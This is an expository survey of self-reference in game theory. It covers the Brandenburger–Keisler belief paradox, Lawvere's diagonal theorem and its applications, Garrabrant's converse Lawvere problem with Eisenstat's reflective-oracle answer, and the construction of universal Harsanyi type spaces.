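Eddie Dekel's *Discussion of "Foundations of game theory"* responded to a later paper in which Binmore called the foundations of game theory "a mess" and again proposed modelling players as machines. Dekel agreed that the foundations needed work but doubted that machines deserved a special place in that work. He argued that any model of how people think rests on some intuition, including the choice of automata over neural networks. Economists who restrict players to simple automata could equally describe them as ordinary players who prefer simple strategies. Dekel also expected the old arguments over which beliefs are reasonable to return as arguments over which machines are reasonable.

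Binmore also objected that the standard model does not allow for conscious choice, because it describes the whole state of the world, including what each player will do. Dekel responded by leaving a player's own action out of the states that player is uncertain about. This removes one source of self-reference without using machines, but it does not specify how a player can predict an opponent who is also predicting, so the diagonal argument still applies.

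Ewerhart (1997), in *Undecidable Statements in Game Theory*, moved the problem from computation to proof. Each player is rational and relies only on what Peano Arithmetic can prove from the assumption that the others are rational in the same sense. The diagonal lemma makes this circular definition legitimate. A player should then ignore any opposing strategy that is provably impossible and treat the rest as possible. But Peano Arithmetic, if it is consistent, can never prove that something is unprovable, since this would amount to proving its own consistency. For a version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue, Ewerhart shows that Peano Arithmetic cannot settle whether a rational player might depart from the standard solution. Ewerhart proposes giving each player a private model of the others, so that no single theory has to describe everyone.

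Rubinstein accepts the diagonal proofs but doubts that they matter much for the study of limited reasoning. He finds the difficulties caused by ordinary limits on time, memory and observation more interesting. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, support this view with the example of a player who must decide whether a very long number is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. The problem is computable, but most people would decline once the extra dollar wasn't worth the computation.

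Computation costs can remove an equilibrium without any diagonal argument. Halpern and Pass let Turing machines play Rock-Paper-Scissors and charge more for programs that randomize. A player who randomizes can then do better by always playing whatever beats the opponent's most likely move. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium, but the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. The machines in this example don't read each other's code. If randomizing is free, an equilibrium exists under fairly natural conditions.

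Barasz and colleagues noted that Binmore rejected cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even though his players could read each other's programs. Rubinstein agrees that "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" is not an algorithm, because it does not determine a move when both players follow it. But he finds nothing illogical in a machine that cooperates exactly when its opponent is the same machine. Two such machines are in equilibrium if the players choose machines rather than actions, because if one player switches to a different machine, the other player's machine defects. Binmore's objection concerns the choice of an action, where defection is still the best response.

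## The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox and the limits of belief models

Binmore's players could read each other's programs. Most game theorists instead describe players by their beliefs, which also leads to self-reference. Whether Ann is rational depends on what she believes Bob will do, whether she thinks Bob is rational depends on what she believes he believes about her, and so on. Epistemic game theory, which studies how players' choices depend on such beliefs, became a distinct research program in the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015).

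Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a combination of beliefs that no two players can have:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

In the paradox, Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Bob's assumption is his strongest belief about Ann, the one that implies all his other beliefs about her. If Ann does believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is true, so she believes his assumption is right. If she doesn't, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she believes his assumption is wrong. Either way there is a contradiction.

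This informal argument assumes that Ann knows her own beliefs. It also depends on the idea of a wrong belief, which makes it resemble the liar paradox. The formal proof requires neither the assumption nor the idea of a wrong belief.

### Believing and assuming

A belief model gives each of two players a set of types and specifies, without probabilities, which of the other player's types each type considers possible. (Brandenburger and Keisler call these types "states" and keep "type" for models that also include strategies.) Every type considers at least one of the other player's types possible, and each player has at least one type that rules out at least one of the other player's types.

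We can identify a statement about Bob with the set of his types for which it is true. Ann *believes* the statement if it is true of every type of Bob that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if it is true of those types and no others. Suppose Bob has three types and Ann considers only the first two possible. She believes both "Bob is of type 1 or 2" and "Bob is of type 1, 2 or 3", but she assumes only the first. Every type therefore has exactly one assumption, from which all its other beliefs about the other player follow.

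A type's beliefs can be wrong. In Brandenburger and Keisler's example for Matching Pennies, Ann assumes that Bob will make one choice, but he makes the other, while Bob is right about both Ann's choice and her beliefs.

"Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" formally means that every type of Bob she considers possible rules out her actual type. Call this statement D. No type of Ann can believe that Bob assumes D. To see why, suppose that some type *a* does.

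- If D is true of *a*, take any type *b* of Bob that *a* considers possible. Since *b* assumes D, *b* considers possible every type of which D is true, including *a*. But D requires *b* to rule *a* out.
- If D is false of *a*, then *a* considers possible some type *b* that also considers *a* possible. Since *b* assumes D, *b* considers possible only types of which D is true. So D is true of *a*.

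The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox is a two-player form of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, with "considers possible" in place of membership.

### The theorem and where the gaps are

A belief model is complete for a language if, whenever a statement in the language about either player is true of at least one of that player's types, some type of the other player assumes it. Brandenburger and Keisler call a statement that breaks this condition a hole. They prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. This language has "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", along with symbols for the model's own relations, so it can express which types consider which others possible.

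Brandenburger had proved a weaker result in 2003 by counting, much as Rubinstein did for types that opponents can read. There are more sets of types than types, so the players cannot have a type for every set. But a language with a finite vocabulary has only as many statements as there are whole numbers, so an infinite set of types has enough types for every statement. Counting therefore doesn't rule out a complete model, and the theorem needs the diagonal argument.

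The proof about D is not enough by itself. If "Bob assumes D" were false of every type of Bob, completeness wouldn't require Ann to have a type that assumes it. Brandenburger and Keisler close this gap by showing that every belief model has a hole at one of six simple statements:

1. a tautology, which is true of every type
2. Bob rules out nothing
3. Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
4. Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
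5. Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
6. Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

Suppose there is no hole at the first four. Then each player has a type that assumes the tautology and so rules out nothing. Working down the list, we reach a type *a* of Ann that believes that Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing.

D must be true of *a*. If it were not, *a* and some type *b* of Bob would consider each other possible. Since *a* considers *b* possible, what *a* believes about Bob is true of *b*, so *b* believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing. Since *b* considers *a* possible, *a* believes that Bob rules out nothing, and therefore *b* rules out nothing. So *b*'s belief about Ann is true of all her types, including the one that rules out nothing. That type considers every type of Bob possible, so no type of Bob rules anything out,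 which contradicts the definition of a belief model.

So D is true of some type of Ann. If there is no hole at D, some type of Bob assumes D, and "Bob assumes D" is true of that type. But no type of Ann can believe "Bob assumes D", so there is a hole at this sixth statement. Brandenburger and Keisler also construct a model with no hole at the first five statements, so the list has to include the sixth.

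An analyst outside the model can state all of this without difficulty. The problem arises only for the players, as with Binmore's machines. If the players can use the analyst's language, they can think about some statements that they cannot assume.

### Weaker requirements that models can meet

The theorem depends on what the players' language can express. If it can't express who considers whom possible, we can easily build a complete model with infinitely many types by assigning one to each statement. But then the players can't describe each other's beliefs, which was the purpose of the model.

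The paradox also depends on the players assuming statements rather than merely believing them. Suppose both players have types numbered 1 to n, with n at least two, and each type is certain that the other player is of the type with the same number. Any statement that is true of some type of Bob is then believed by the matching type of Ann. This works because a type can believe a statement while also believing much more. There is also no difficulty if only Ann's types have to cover all the statements about Bob, since we can give her one type for every non-empty set of his types. The difficulty arises when Bob's types must also cover all the statements about Ann.

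Brandenburger and Keisler's most useful positive result concerns a language without negation. In this "positive" language, players can use "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". If the sets of strategies are finite or countable, some model is complete for this language. Players in such a model can't express D, but they can express its opposite, that Ann considers possible some type of Bob that considers her possible.

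The proof uses topology. Each type is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. For every non-empty compact set of one player's strategy–type pairs, the other player has a type that assumes it. Every positive statement defines a compact set, so some type assumes that set. The set of cases in which a statement is false need not be compact, so the proof does not extend to negation.

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) uses fixed points to explain the role of negation in the paradox. It shows that, under the paradox's conditions, every operation on statements that can be expressed in the language would have a fixed point, meaning a statement equivalent to the result of applying the operation to it. Negation has no fixed point, since no statement is equivalent to its own denial. Without negation, making an operation's input true can never make its output false, and such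 operations do have fixed points under fairly general conditions. Continuity similarly ensured that fixed points existed in the 1954 work on public forecasts. The paper also extends the paradox to longer chains of players and reduces it to Lawvere's general theorem about diagonal arguments.

### Why game theorists want complete models

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never earns less and sometimes earns more. Game theorists often delete weakly dominated strategies, then delete any that are weakly dominated in the smaller game, and so on. In this example, Ann chooses the row and Bob the column.

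| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

For Bob, Left weakly dominates Right because both give him the same payoff if Ann plays Up, but Left gives him more if she plays Down. Once Right is eliminated, Ann does better with Up, so only Up and Left survive. But Bob has a reason to avoid Right only if he thinks Ann might play Down. If he follows the argument to the end, he is certain that she will play Up, and he no longer has a reason to prefer Left.

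*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) avoids this difficulty with lexicographic beliefs, which are ranked lists of probability distributions. A player uses the second distribution only to break ties under the first, the third only to break any ties that remain, and so on. Bob can then treat Up as infinitely more likely than Down and still choose Left in case Ann plays Down. Lee (2009) makes the general point in *Epistemic Foundations of Iterated Admissibility* that rational players who never rule out any scenario will avoid weakly dominated strategies.

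To justify the later rounds of deletion, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler also require the model to be complete. In the example, Down is rational for Ann only if she thinks Right is at least as likely as Left. Without completeness, the model might have no type of Ann who thinks so. Bob could then infer from her rationality alone that she will play Up, just because the modeller left that type out, even though the first round of deletion leaves Down in the game. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) also consider a rich set of types crucial for deriving repeated deletion from players' reasoning.

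Battigalli and Siniscalchi used completeness in 2002 for games in which players move in sequence. Brandenburger and Keisler note that both approaches also support backward induction, in which players reason from the last move to the first, if everyone sees all earlier moves and the payoffs don't contain certain ties.

These results are consistent with the paradox because both rely on topological assumptions that in effect limit what the players can express. Many complete models with probabilistic beliefs exist under similar assumptions. The paradox shows that some such limit is unavoidable, so it would be good to have a reason for it beyond making the proofs work. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether there is a logic that has complete models for every game, can express rationality and belief in rationality, and yields the familiar solutions.

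The word "assumes" can also mislead here. In the 2006 paradox it refers to a strongest belief, but *Admissibility in Games* defines it using comparisons in which one event is infinitely more likely than another.

### Doubts about "assumes"

Abramsky and Zvesper remark that the pattern "Ann believes that Bob assumes" is "not familiar as it stands". Ann's belief is a strong one, because she has to be certain that Bob believes D and that he believes nothing about her that doesn't follow from D. People are seldom certain of the limits of another person's beliefs. Bob's attitude, however, is not unusual in the model, since every type has a strongest belief by definition.

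Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, consider the objection that a real person may have no strongest belief. They reply that the paradox still arises if we replace "the strongest proposition that Bob believes" with "the strangest", "the boldest", or any other description that picks out a single proposition. They conclude that the paradox comes from describing a belief without stating its content, and that having two people involved matters less than others had thought.

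Their version has to assume that Ann is right about her own beliefs and fully aware of them, whereas Brandenburger and Keisler's proof doesn't involve her beliefs about herself at all. It also doesn't change the theorem about complete models, which does depend on strongest beliefs and on two players. Complete models exist if types need only believe each statement, or if only one player's types have to cover all the statements.

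### Comparisons with Moore's and Yablo's paradoxes

G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p", although the sentence may be true. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, asks whether the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox is of this kind. In a general sense it is, because Ann can never believe that Bob assumes D. "Bob assumes D" is therefore equivalent to "Bob assumes D, and Ann does not believe it", which has Moore's form. But any statement that Ann can never believe is equivalent to one of Moore's form in the same way.

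To show that nobody can believe Moore's sentence, we have to assume that people who believe something also believe that they believe it. Otherwise, someone could consistently believe p and also believe, mistakenly, that they don't believe it. Ann's inability to believe that Bob assumes D has a different cause. It requires only that her beliefs are consistent, and Yamada traces it to the same diagonal construction as Russell's paradox. Holliday and Pacuit's version is closer to Moore's in this respect, since it depends on Ann's knowledge of her own beliefs.

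Karimi (2017), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, tries to produce the contradiction without direct self-reference. The argument follows Stephen Yablo's 1993 paradox, an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. If one sentence is true, all the later ones are untrue, but then the next sentence is also true, because everything after it is untrue. So every sentence must be untrue, which would make them all true. No sentence in the list refers to itself, although philosophers still dispute whether the paradox is free of circularity.

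Karimi uses two infinite sequences of players, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …. Each Aᵢ believes that Bᵢ assumes that every later Aⱼ believes that Bⱼ's assumption is wrong. Suppose A₁ thinks that B₁'s assumption is right. Karimi infers that A₂ and every later Aⱼ believe that their partners' assumptions are wrong. But B₂ assumes exactly this about the players after A₂, so A₂ should think that B₂ is right. If A₁ instead thinks that B₁ is wrong, then some later Aₖ thinks that Bₖ is right, and the same argument applies to that pair. The argument is weak where it moves from A₁'s beliefs about the later players to what they actually believe, because nothing in the setup makes A₁'s beliefs true.

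Karimi also gives a formal version, in which a single Ann and Bob hold beliefs at an infinite series of moments. The theorem is that Ann cannot believe at every moment that Bob assumes that D will hold from the next moment on. One of its conditions is that no type of Ann ever rules anything out. But Karimi's definition of a model, like Brandenburger and Keisler's, requires at least one type of Ann to rule something out. No model meets both requirements, so the theorem is vacuously true.

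## Lawvere's theorem as a common form of the diagonal arguments

The same diagonal argument rules out Turing's halting machine, Binmore's perfect predictor and the complete belief models of Brandenburger and Keisler. In 1969 F. William Lawvere published a short theorem that has many such arguments as special cases. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006) reprints the paper with a commentary, according to which the paper's original aim was to demystify Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory can't define truth for its own sentences.

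Lawvere's theorem for sets concerns a table with a row and a column for every member of a set A. The entry in row a and column x is E(a, x), a member of a set B, so each row is a function from A to B. If every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function from B to B has a fixed point.

1. Take any function g from B to B.
2. Apply g to the diagonal entries to get a new function, h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
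3. Since h is a function from A to B, it appears as some row a, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
4. In column a, this gives E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

So E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. A diagonal argument uses the contrapositive of the theorem. If some g has no fixed point, then h is a function from A to B that is missing from the table.

### Cantor, Russell and the halting problem

Let B = {0, 1}, and let g be negation, which swaps 0 and 1 and so has no fixed point. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) derives many results this way, including these three.

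| | Members of A | E(a, x) is 1 when | What the missing row means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | Any objects, each labelling a subset of A | x is in the subset that a labels | Some subset of A has no label |
| Russell's paradox | Sets | x is a member of a | No set contains exactly the sets that are not members of themselves |
| Halting problem | Numbers of machines | Machine a halts on input x | No machine halts on exactly those x for which machine x runs forever on x |

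Russell's case is a paradox only for someone who believes that every property defines a set. Yanofsky compares it with the village barber who shaves exactly the villagers who don't shave themselves. Everyone accepts that no such village exists, but people find it more disturbing that some collections are not sets.

The halting problem takes an extra step, because the table of which programs halt on which inputs exists and the question is whether a machine can compute it. If one could, the reversing machine from the standard proof would supply a row missing from the table. Yanofsky represents that machine's endless loop with a negation function that sends 0 to 1 and is undefined at 1.

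Yanofsky shows that adding a third truth value, "meaningless", does not avoid the paradox. Some philosophers have given the liar sentence this value, but the sentence "this sentence is false or meaningless" is then still paradoxical. It corresponds to the function that sends "true" to "false" and both "false" and "meaningless" to "true", which has no fixed point either.

For programs, a third value does help. Suppose an entry may be 0, 1 or "never answers". A universal machine then computes a table that contains every function a program can compute, including those with gaps. A program that reverses its own answer runs forever, so "never answers" is a fixed point. The same thing happened to programs A and B in Matching Pennies. The trick used with the liar sentence doesn't work here, because no program can turn every failure to answer into an answer.

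Yanofsky also shows that the diagonal is only the simplest choice of entries to change. Any choice of one entry per column works, as long as every row contains at least one chosen entry. Yanofsky therefore asks whether self-reference is essential to these arguments, but does not answer the question.

### Using the theorem to find fixed points

With ordinary sets, the theorem is useful only for proving that a table is missing some function. Higuchi (2025) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that a table can contain every function from A to B only if A is non-empty and B has exactly one member. If B has two or more members, some function from B to itself has no fixed point.

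Lawvere therefore stated the theorem for categories. A category consists of objects and certain maps between them, such as spaces and continuous functions. The table then needs rows only for maps in the category, and the theorem guarantees fixed points only for those maps. The proof itself needs only the row for h.

The diagonal lemma of arithmetic is an example. Let the rows and columns both be formulas with one free variable, each expressing a property of numbers. The entry E(a, x) is the sentence "the Gödel number of x has property a". Given a property P, let g turn each sentence s into the sentence "the Gödel number of s has P". The row for h exists because arithmetic can describe how to substitute a number into a formula. The fixed point is a sentence equivalent to the statement that its own Gödel number has P.

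This example also shows that each application of the common form must still check that its functions are well defined. Yanofsky treats provably equivalent sentences as the same object. But equivalent sentences have different Gödel numbers, and one number may have P when another doesn't, so g is not well defined. Higuchi avoids this problem by working directly with the codes of formulas.

### From one person to two

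The Brandenburger–Keisler argument doesn't fit the theorem directly, because Ann's types have beliefs about Bob's types, so the rows of the table are Ann's types and the columns are Bob's. Abramsky and Zvesper solve this by combining two tables. The first has a 1 wherever a type of Ann considers a type of Bob possible, and the second does the same for Bob's beliefs about Ann. In the combined table, the rows and columns are both Ann's types. The entry in row x and column x′ is 1 if x considers possible some type of Bob that considers x′ possible.

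A type of Bob "assumes" a statement p about Ann if its row has 1s exactly where p is true. Suppose type a of Ann believes that Bob assumes p. Then every type of Bob that a considers possible has the row p, and there is at least one such type, so row a of the combined table is also p. If Ann has a type like this for every p, every statement about her is a row of the combined table, and Lawvere's proof applies.

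This explains the unfamiliar pattern "Ann believes that Bob assumes". If Bob only believed p, his row might have fewer 1s than p, and so might the combined row. Belief is enough for Ann, because combining copies of the same row gives that row again.

The diagonal entry for a type of Ann is 1 if she considers possible some type of Bob that considers her possible. This is the negation of D, the statement that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong. For any operation on truth values, let p be the result of applying it to the diagonal entries. If type a believes that Bob assumes p, then a's diagonal entry is a fixed point of the operation. Choosing negation as the operation gives the paradox.

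The argument needs very little logic. Abramsky and Zvesper carry it out in regular logic, which builds formulas with only "and" and "there is" and can express that whenever one such formula holds, another does. Negation comes in only as the operation at the end. Moving to intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, therefore doesn't help the players, because no statement is equivalent to its own negation there either.

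The argument extends to more people. Suppose Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes p, where p is about Ann. If Ann considers some type of Bob possible, and believes that Bob considers some type of Carol possible, then combining three tables again produces the row p. A chain of any length works if it returns to Ann and the last person assumes p. If there is only one person, who assumes things about her own types, this is Lawvere's argument.

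Abramsky and Zvesper also look for models without holes. Ann's types should correspond one-to-one with the permitted sets of Bob's strategy–type pairs, and Bob's types with the permitted sets of Ann's, so the two sets of types must solve a pair of equations. Cantor's theorem rules out a solution if every set is permitted, but solutions exist if, for example, only finite sets or only compact sets are permitted. The compact sets give a model closely related to the one Brandenburger and Keisler built for their positive language.

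### Probabilities in place of two values

Now let B be the interval from 0 to 1, read as the probability of some action, and allow only continuous functions. Negation becomes the function that sends p to 1 − p, which has a fixed point at one half. By Brouwer's theorem, every other continuous function from the interval to itself has a fixed point too. Lawvere's theorem therefore does not rule out a table containing every continuous function. It does rule out such a table when B is a circle, because a rotation moves every point.

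The table can fail to exist even without this obstacle. Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* gives an example in which 0 is below 1 and only order-preserving functions are allowed. This rules out negation, and the remaining functions from {0, 1} to itself (two constants and the identity) all have fixed points. Even so, no ordered set Y has an order-preserving map onto the set of all order-preserving functions from Y to {0, 1}.

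In 2017 Scott Garrabrant posed the converse Lawvere problem, which the AI Alignment Forum republished in 2018. It asks whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto [0,1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to the interval [0,1]. Garrabrant thinks of the members of X as agents that read each other before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent cooperates with a probability that depends continuously on the opponent, and every such policy must belong to some agent. If such a space exists, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's. This would be surprising because Brouwer's theorem doesn't seem to involve self-reference.

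In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asked for a stronger property. A continuous map f from X to [0,1]^X is ubiquitous if, for every continuous map g from X to [0,1]^X, some agent x has f(x) = g(x). Let g assign to each agent B the policy of treating every opponent the way that opponent treats B. If f is ubiquitous, there is an agent whose policy is to treat every opponent the way that opponent treats it. Garrabrant calls this agent a true FairBot.

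An UnfairBot cooperates with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot meets UnfairBot, FairBot has to match its opponent and UnfairBot has to differ, as in Matching Pennies. No pair of definite moves satisfies both conditions, but if the bots can randomize, both cooperate with probability 1/2.

### Eisenstat's answer

Sam Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, answers both questions "in spirit" by replacing continuity with computability. The agents are numbered programs that can query a reflective oracle about each other's output probabilities. A function g from whole numbers to the interval [0, 1] counts as computable if some such program, given n, outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise. Eisenstat proves that a program with the same oracle can compute a table whose rows include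 every such function.

The obstacle is that some programs never produce an output. Eisenstat's main lemma converts each program into one that produces an output with probability one. The new program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and queries the oracle about whether the old program outputs 1 with a probability above the midpoint. Then it flips a coin. On heads, it stops and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". On tails, it keeps the upper half of the interval for "yes" or the lower half for "no", and repeats the procedure.

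Suppose the old program outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The new program outputs 1 in the first round with probability 0.5, 0 in the second with probability 0.25, and 1 in the third with probability 0.125. Over all rounds, the probabilities of outputting 1 add up to 0.7. If the old program sometimes runs forever, the new one divides the probability of that happening between 0 and 1 in a way that depends on the oracle.

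Reversing the diagonal no longer leads to a contradiction. The function 1 − E(n, n) is computable, so it appears as some row a. Then E(a, a) = 1 − E(a, a), so E(a, a) is one half. Eisenstat also uses the recursion theorem to prove the ubiquitous version, so these programs include a true FairBot.

The post also proves Brouwer's theorem in any finite number of dimensions, using Lawvere's argument and an oracle that can compute the given continuous function. Eisenstat acknowledges that this is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's.

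Eisenstat left the original question about topological spaces open. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, argues that no such space exists, but one step probably fails. It requires a restricted universe of numbers in which some continuous function from the interval to itself has no fixed point. This can happen for functions on a square, but every computable function from the interval to itself has a computable fixed point.

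Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, come close to a positive answer by changing the logic. They construct a topos, roughly a mathematical universe with its own internal logic, in which the whole numbers map onto [0,1]^ℕ, the set of all infinite sequences of numbers from the interval. Brouwer's theorem follows easily from Lawvere's inside this topos, but the law of excluded middle and a weak form of the axiom of choice both fail there. Eisenstat had expected that the reflective-oracle result could be restated in a setting of roughly this kind.

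### Which fixed point

Lawvere's theorem guarantees a fixed point but doesn't determine which one. If g leaves every value unchanged, every value is a fixed point, and the proof produces whichever one is in the table at the diagonal entry it uses. Even two programs that compute the same function h can have different diagonal entries.

No continuous rule can choose a fixed point for every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Let g add a small number t to its input and cut off the result at 0 or 1. If t is positive, the only fixed point is 1, and if t is negative, it is 0, so a tiny change in g can move the fixed point from one end to the other. Therefore, even if Garrabrant's space exists, it can't have a continuous rule that finds an agent for each policy, because Lawvere's proof would turn that rule into a continuous choice of fixed points. Higuchi accordingly separates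 the existence of a fixed point from the stronger claim that one procedure finds a fixed point for every function.

In a game, which fixed point is chosen can matter more than whether one exists. When two true FairBots meet, each cooperates with the same probability as the other, and every probability from 0 (certain defection) to 1 (certain cooperation) satisfies this condition. With Eisenstat's programs, the reflective oracle determines the probability, and different oracles may give different ones. Similarly, in logic, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence equivalent to its own provability, but Löb's theorem is needed to show that the sentence is true.

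## Type spaces and the existence of infinite belief hierarchies

Brandenburger and Keisler's belief models leave out probabilities, but most game theorists use models that include them. Probabilistic models go back to the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted to analyse games whose rules the players don't fully know. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gives the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs (a first-order belief), on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs (a second-order belief), and so on without end. Each belief above the first order is a probability distribution over beliefs of the order below. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of such games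 had made so little progress.

Harsanyi replaced the original game with one that begins with a lottery. The lottery gives each player a type, which determines the player's private information, including beliefs about the other players. Players see only their own type, but they all know the odds of the lottery. They now know the rules completely and, like card players, lack only the result of a chance move. Game theorists already had methods for such games. The model also covers players who don't know which strategies an opponent has, because the modeller can treat an unavailable strategy as an available one with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it.

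### Reading beliefs off a small type space

Suppose that Ann and Bob run competing firms. Bob knows whether his costs are high or low. Ann has a consultant's estimate, also high or low, which may be wrong and which Bob hasn't seen. Each player then has two types, and the lottery has four possible results:

| | Bob's costs are high | Bob's costs are low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has a high estimate | 0.4 | 0.1 |
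| Ann has a low estimate | 0.2 | 0.3 |

- **First order.** With a high estimate, Ann believes that Bob's costs are high with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. With a low estimate, her probability is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Bob is certain either way.
- **Second order.** If Bob's costs are high, he gives probability 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 to Ann's having a high estimate. So he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that her probability for high costs is 0.8 and a 1/3 chance that it is 0.4. If his costs are low, these chances are 1/4 and 3/4.
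- **Third order.** With a high estimate, Ann gives probability 0.8 to Bob's thinking there is a 2/3 chance that her first-order probability is 0.8. She gives probability 0.2 to his thinking that this chance is only 1/4. With a low estimate, she gives these two cases probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

Beliefs of every higher order follow in the same way, so four numbers determine the whole infinite hierarchy. The lottery is a common prior, a single distribution from which each player's beliefs follow once they learn their own type.

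Beliefs of very high order can affect players' choices, and a type space for the "email game" in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Oyama 2015) helps to show how. The state is good or bad, and only Ann observes it. If it is good, her computer emails Bob's, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message is lost. Each message is lost with a small probability ε. A player's type is the number of messages that the player's computer has sent.

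If Ann's computer has sent n ≥ 1 messages, either her last message or Bob's reply to it was lost. She therefore assigns probability 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than one half, to the possibility that Bob's computer has sent only n − 1. Bob's beliefs have the same form, and if his computer has sent nothing, he assigns this probability to the bad state.

Now suppose each player can invest or wait. Waiting earns 0. Investing earns 1 if the state is good and both invest, and otherwise loses 1. If Ann has sent no messages, she knows the state is bad and waits. If Bob has sent none, he thinks the state is probably bad and waits too. If Ann has sent one message, she knows the state is good, but she thinks Bob has probably sent none, so she waits. The same argument applies to each type in turn, so nobody invests even after a hundred messages. If it were common knowledge that the state was good, both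 investing would be an equilibrium.

### A space that contains every type

A modeller who chooses a small type space may leave out a real player's type. This raises the question of whether a universal type space exists, meaning one into which every other type space with the same players and states of nature maps in exactly one way that preserves beliefs. A state of nature specifies the facts the players are uncertain about, such as Bob's costs.

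Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, constructed such a space directly from the hierarchies. Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993), gave a more elementary construction, which Oyama sets out for two players. Let S be the set of states of nature, and let Δ(X) be the set of probability distributions on a set X. Then define

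X₀ = S, X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀), X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁), and so on.

X₀ is the set of states of nature. A member of X₁ specifies a state of nature and the other player's first-order belief, and a member of X₂ also specifies the other player's second-order belief. A player's belief hierarchy is an infinite list of probability distributions, the first on X₀, the second on X₁, and so on.

The construction has three steps.

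1. Keep only the coherent hierarchies, whose higher-order beliefs agree with their lower-order ones. If Ann's first-order probability for high costs is 0.8, her second-order belief, which covers Bob's costs and his first-order belief jointly, must also give high costs a total probability of 0.8.
2. Turn each coherent hierarchy into a single distribution over S and the other player's complete hierarchies. The list already gives a probability to every event that concerns finitely many orders of belief. Brandenburger and Dekel use Kolmogorov's extension theorem to show that exactly one distribution on the infinite product agrees with all of these. The theorem applies if S is a complete, separable metric space, which covers any finite set and the real line.
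3. Remove types that give positive probability to incoherent hierarchies of the other player. Then remove types that give positive probability to the types just removed, and repeat this forever. The types that survive every round make up the universal space T.

The types in T correspond one-to-one with the distributions in Δ(S × T). So a type is a belief about the world and the other player's type, as Harsanyi had proposed, and every such belief has a type in T.

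Mertens and Zamir assume that S is compact and use Riesz's representation theorem for the second step. They also prove that finite models can approximate any model within the universal space arbitrarily closely, which gives some support to the usual practice of assuming finitely many types. But the approximation is of beliefs, and players with similar beliefs may behave very differently. After a hundred messages in the email game, the players' beliefs differ only at very high orders from those they would hold if the good state were common knowledge, yet they still don't invest.

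### Coherent beliefs that belong to no type

These constructions need topology for the second step. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, avoid topology by collecting types that already exist. They describe a type by listing all the true statements of the form "this player gives event E a probability of at least p", where E may itself concern beliefs. Their universal space consists of every description that fits some type in some type space. The extension problem does not arise, because each description comes from a type that already has a suitable distribution, which they can carry over to the new space.

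Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, show why they couldn't simply take all the coherent hierarchies. Their example uses a shrinking sequence of sets of numbers between 0 and 1. No number belongs to all of the sets, but any measurable set containing one of them has length 1. For any n, it is possible to choose one number from each of the first n sets so that the numbers are all equal and their common value is uniformly distributed, because the members of the last set belong to all the others. The resulting distributions agree with one another, but no distribution extends them to the whole sequence, because the common value would have to belong to every set.

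Heifetz and Samet turn the positions in such a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … into orders of belief by encoding it as "the state is s₀, Bob is certain that it is s₁, Bob is certain that Ann is certain that it is s₂", and so on. After a rearrangement that lets every position use the same set of states, they obtain a hierarchy for Ann that is coherent at every finite order but matches no distribution over Bob's complete hierarchies. Therefore, no type in any type space has this hierarchy.

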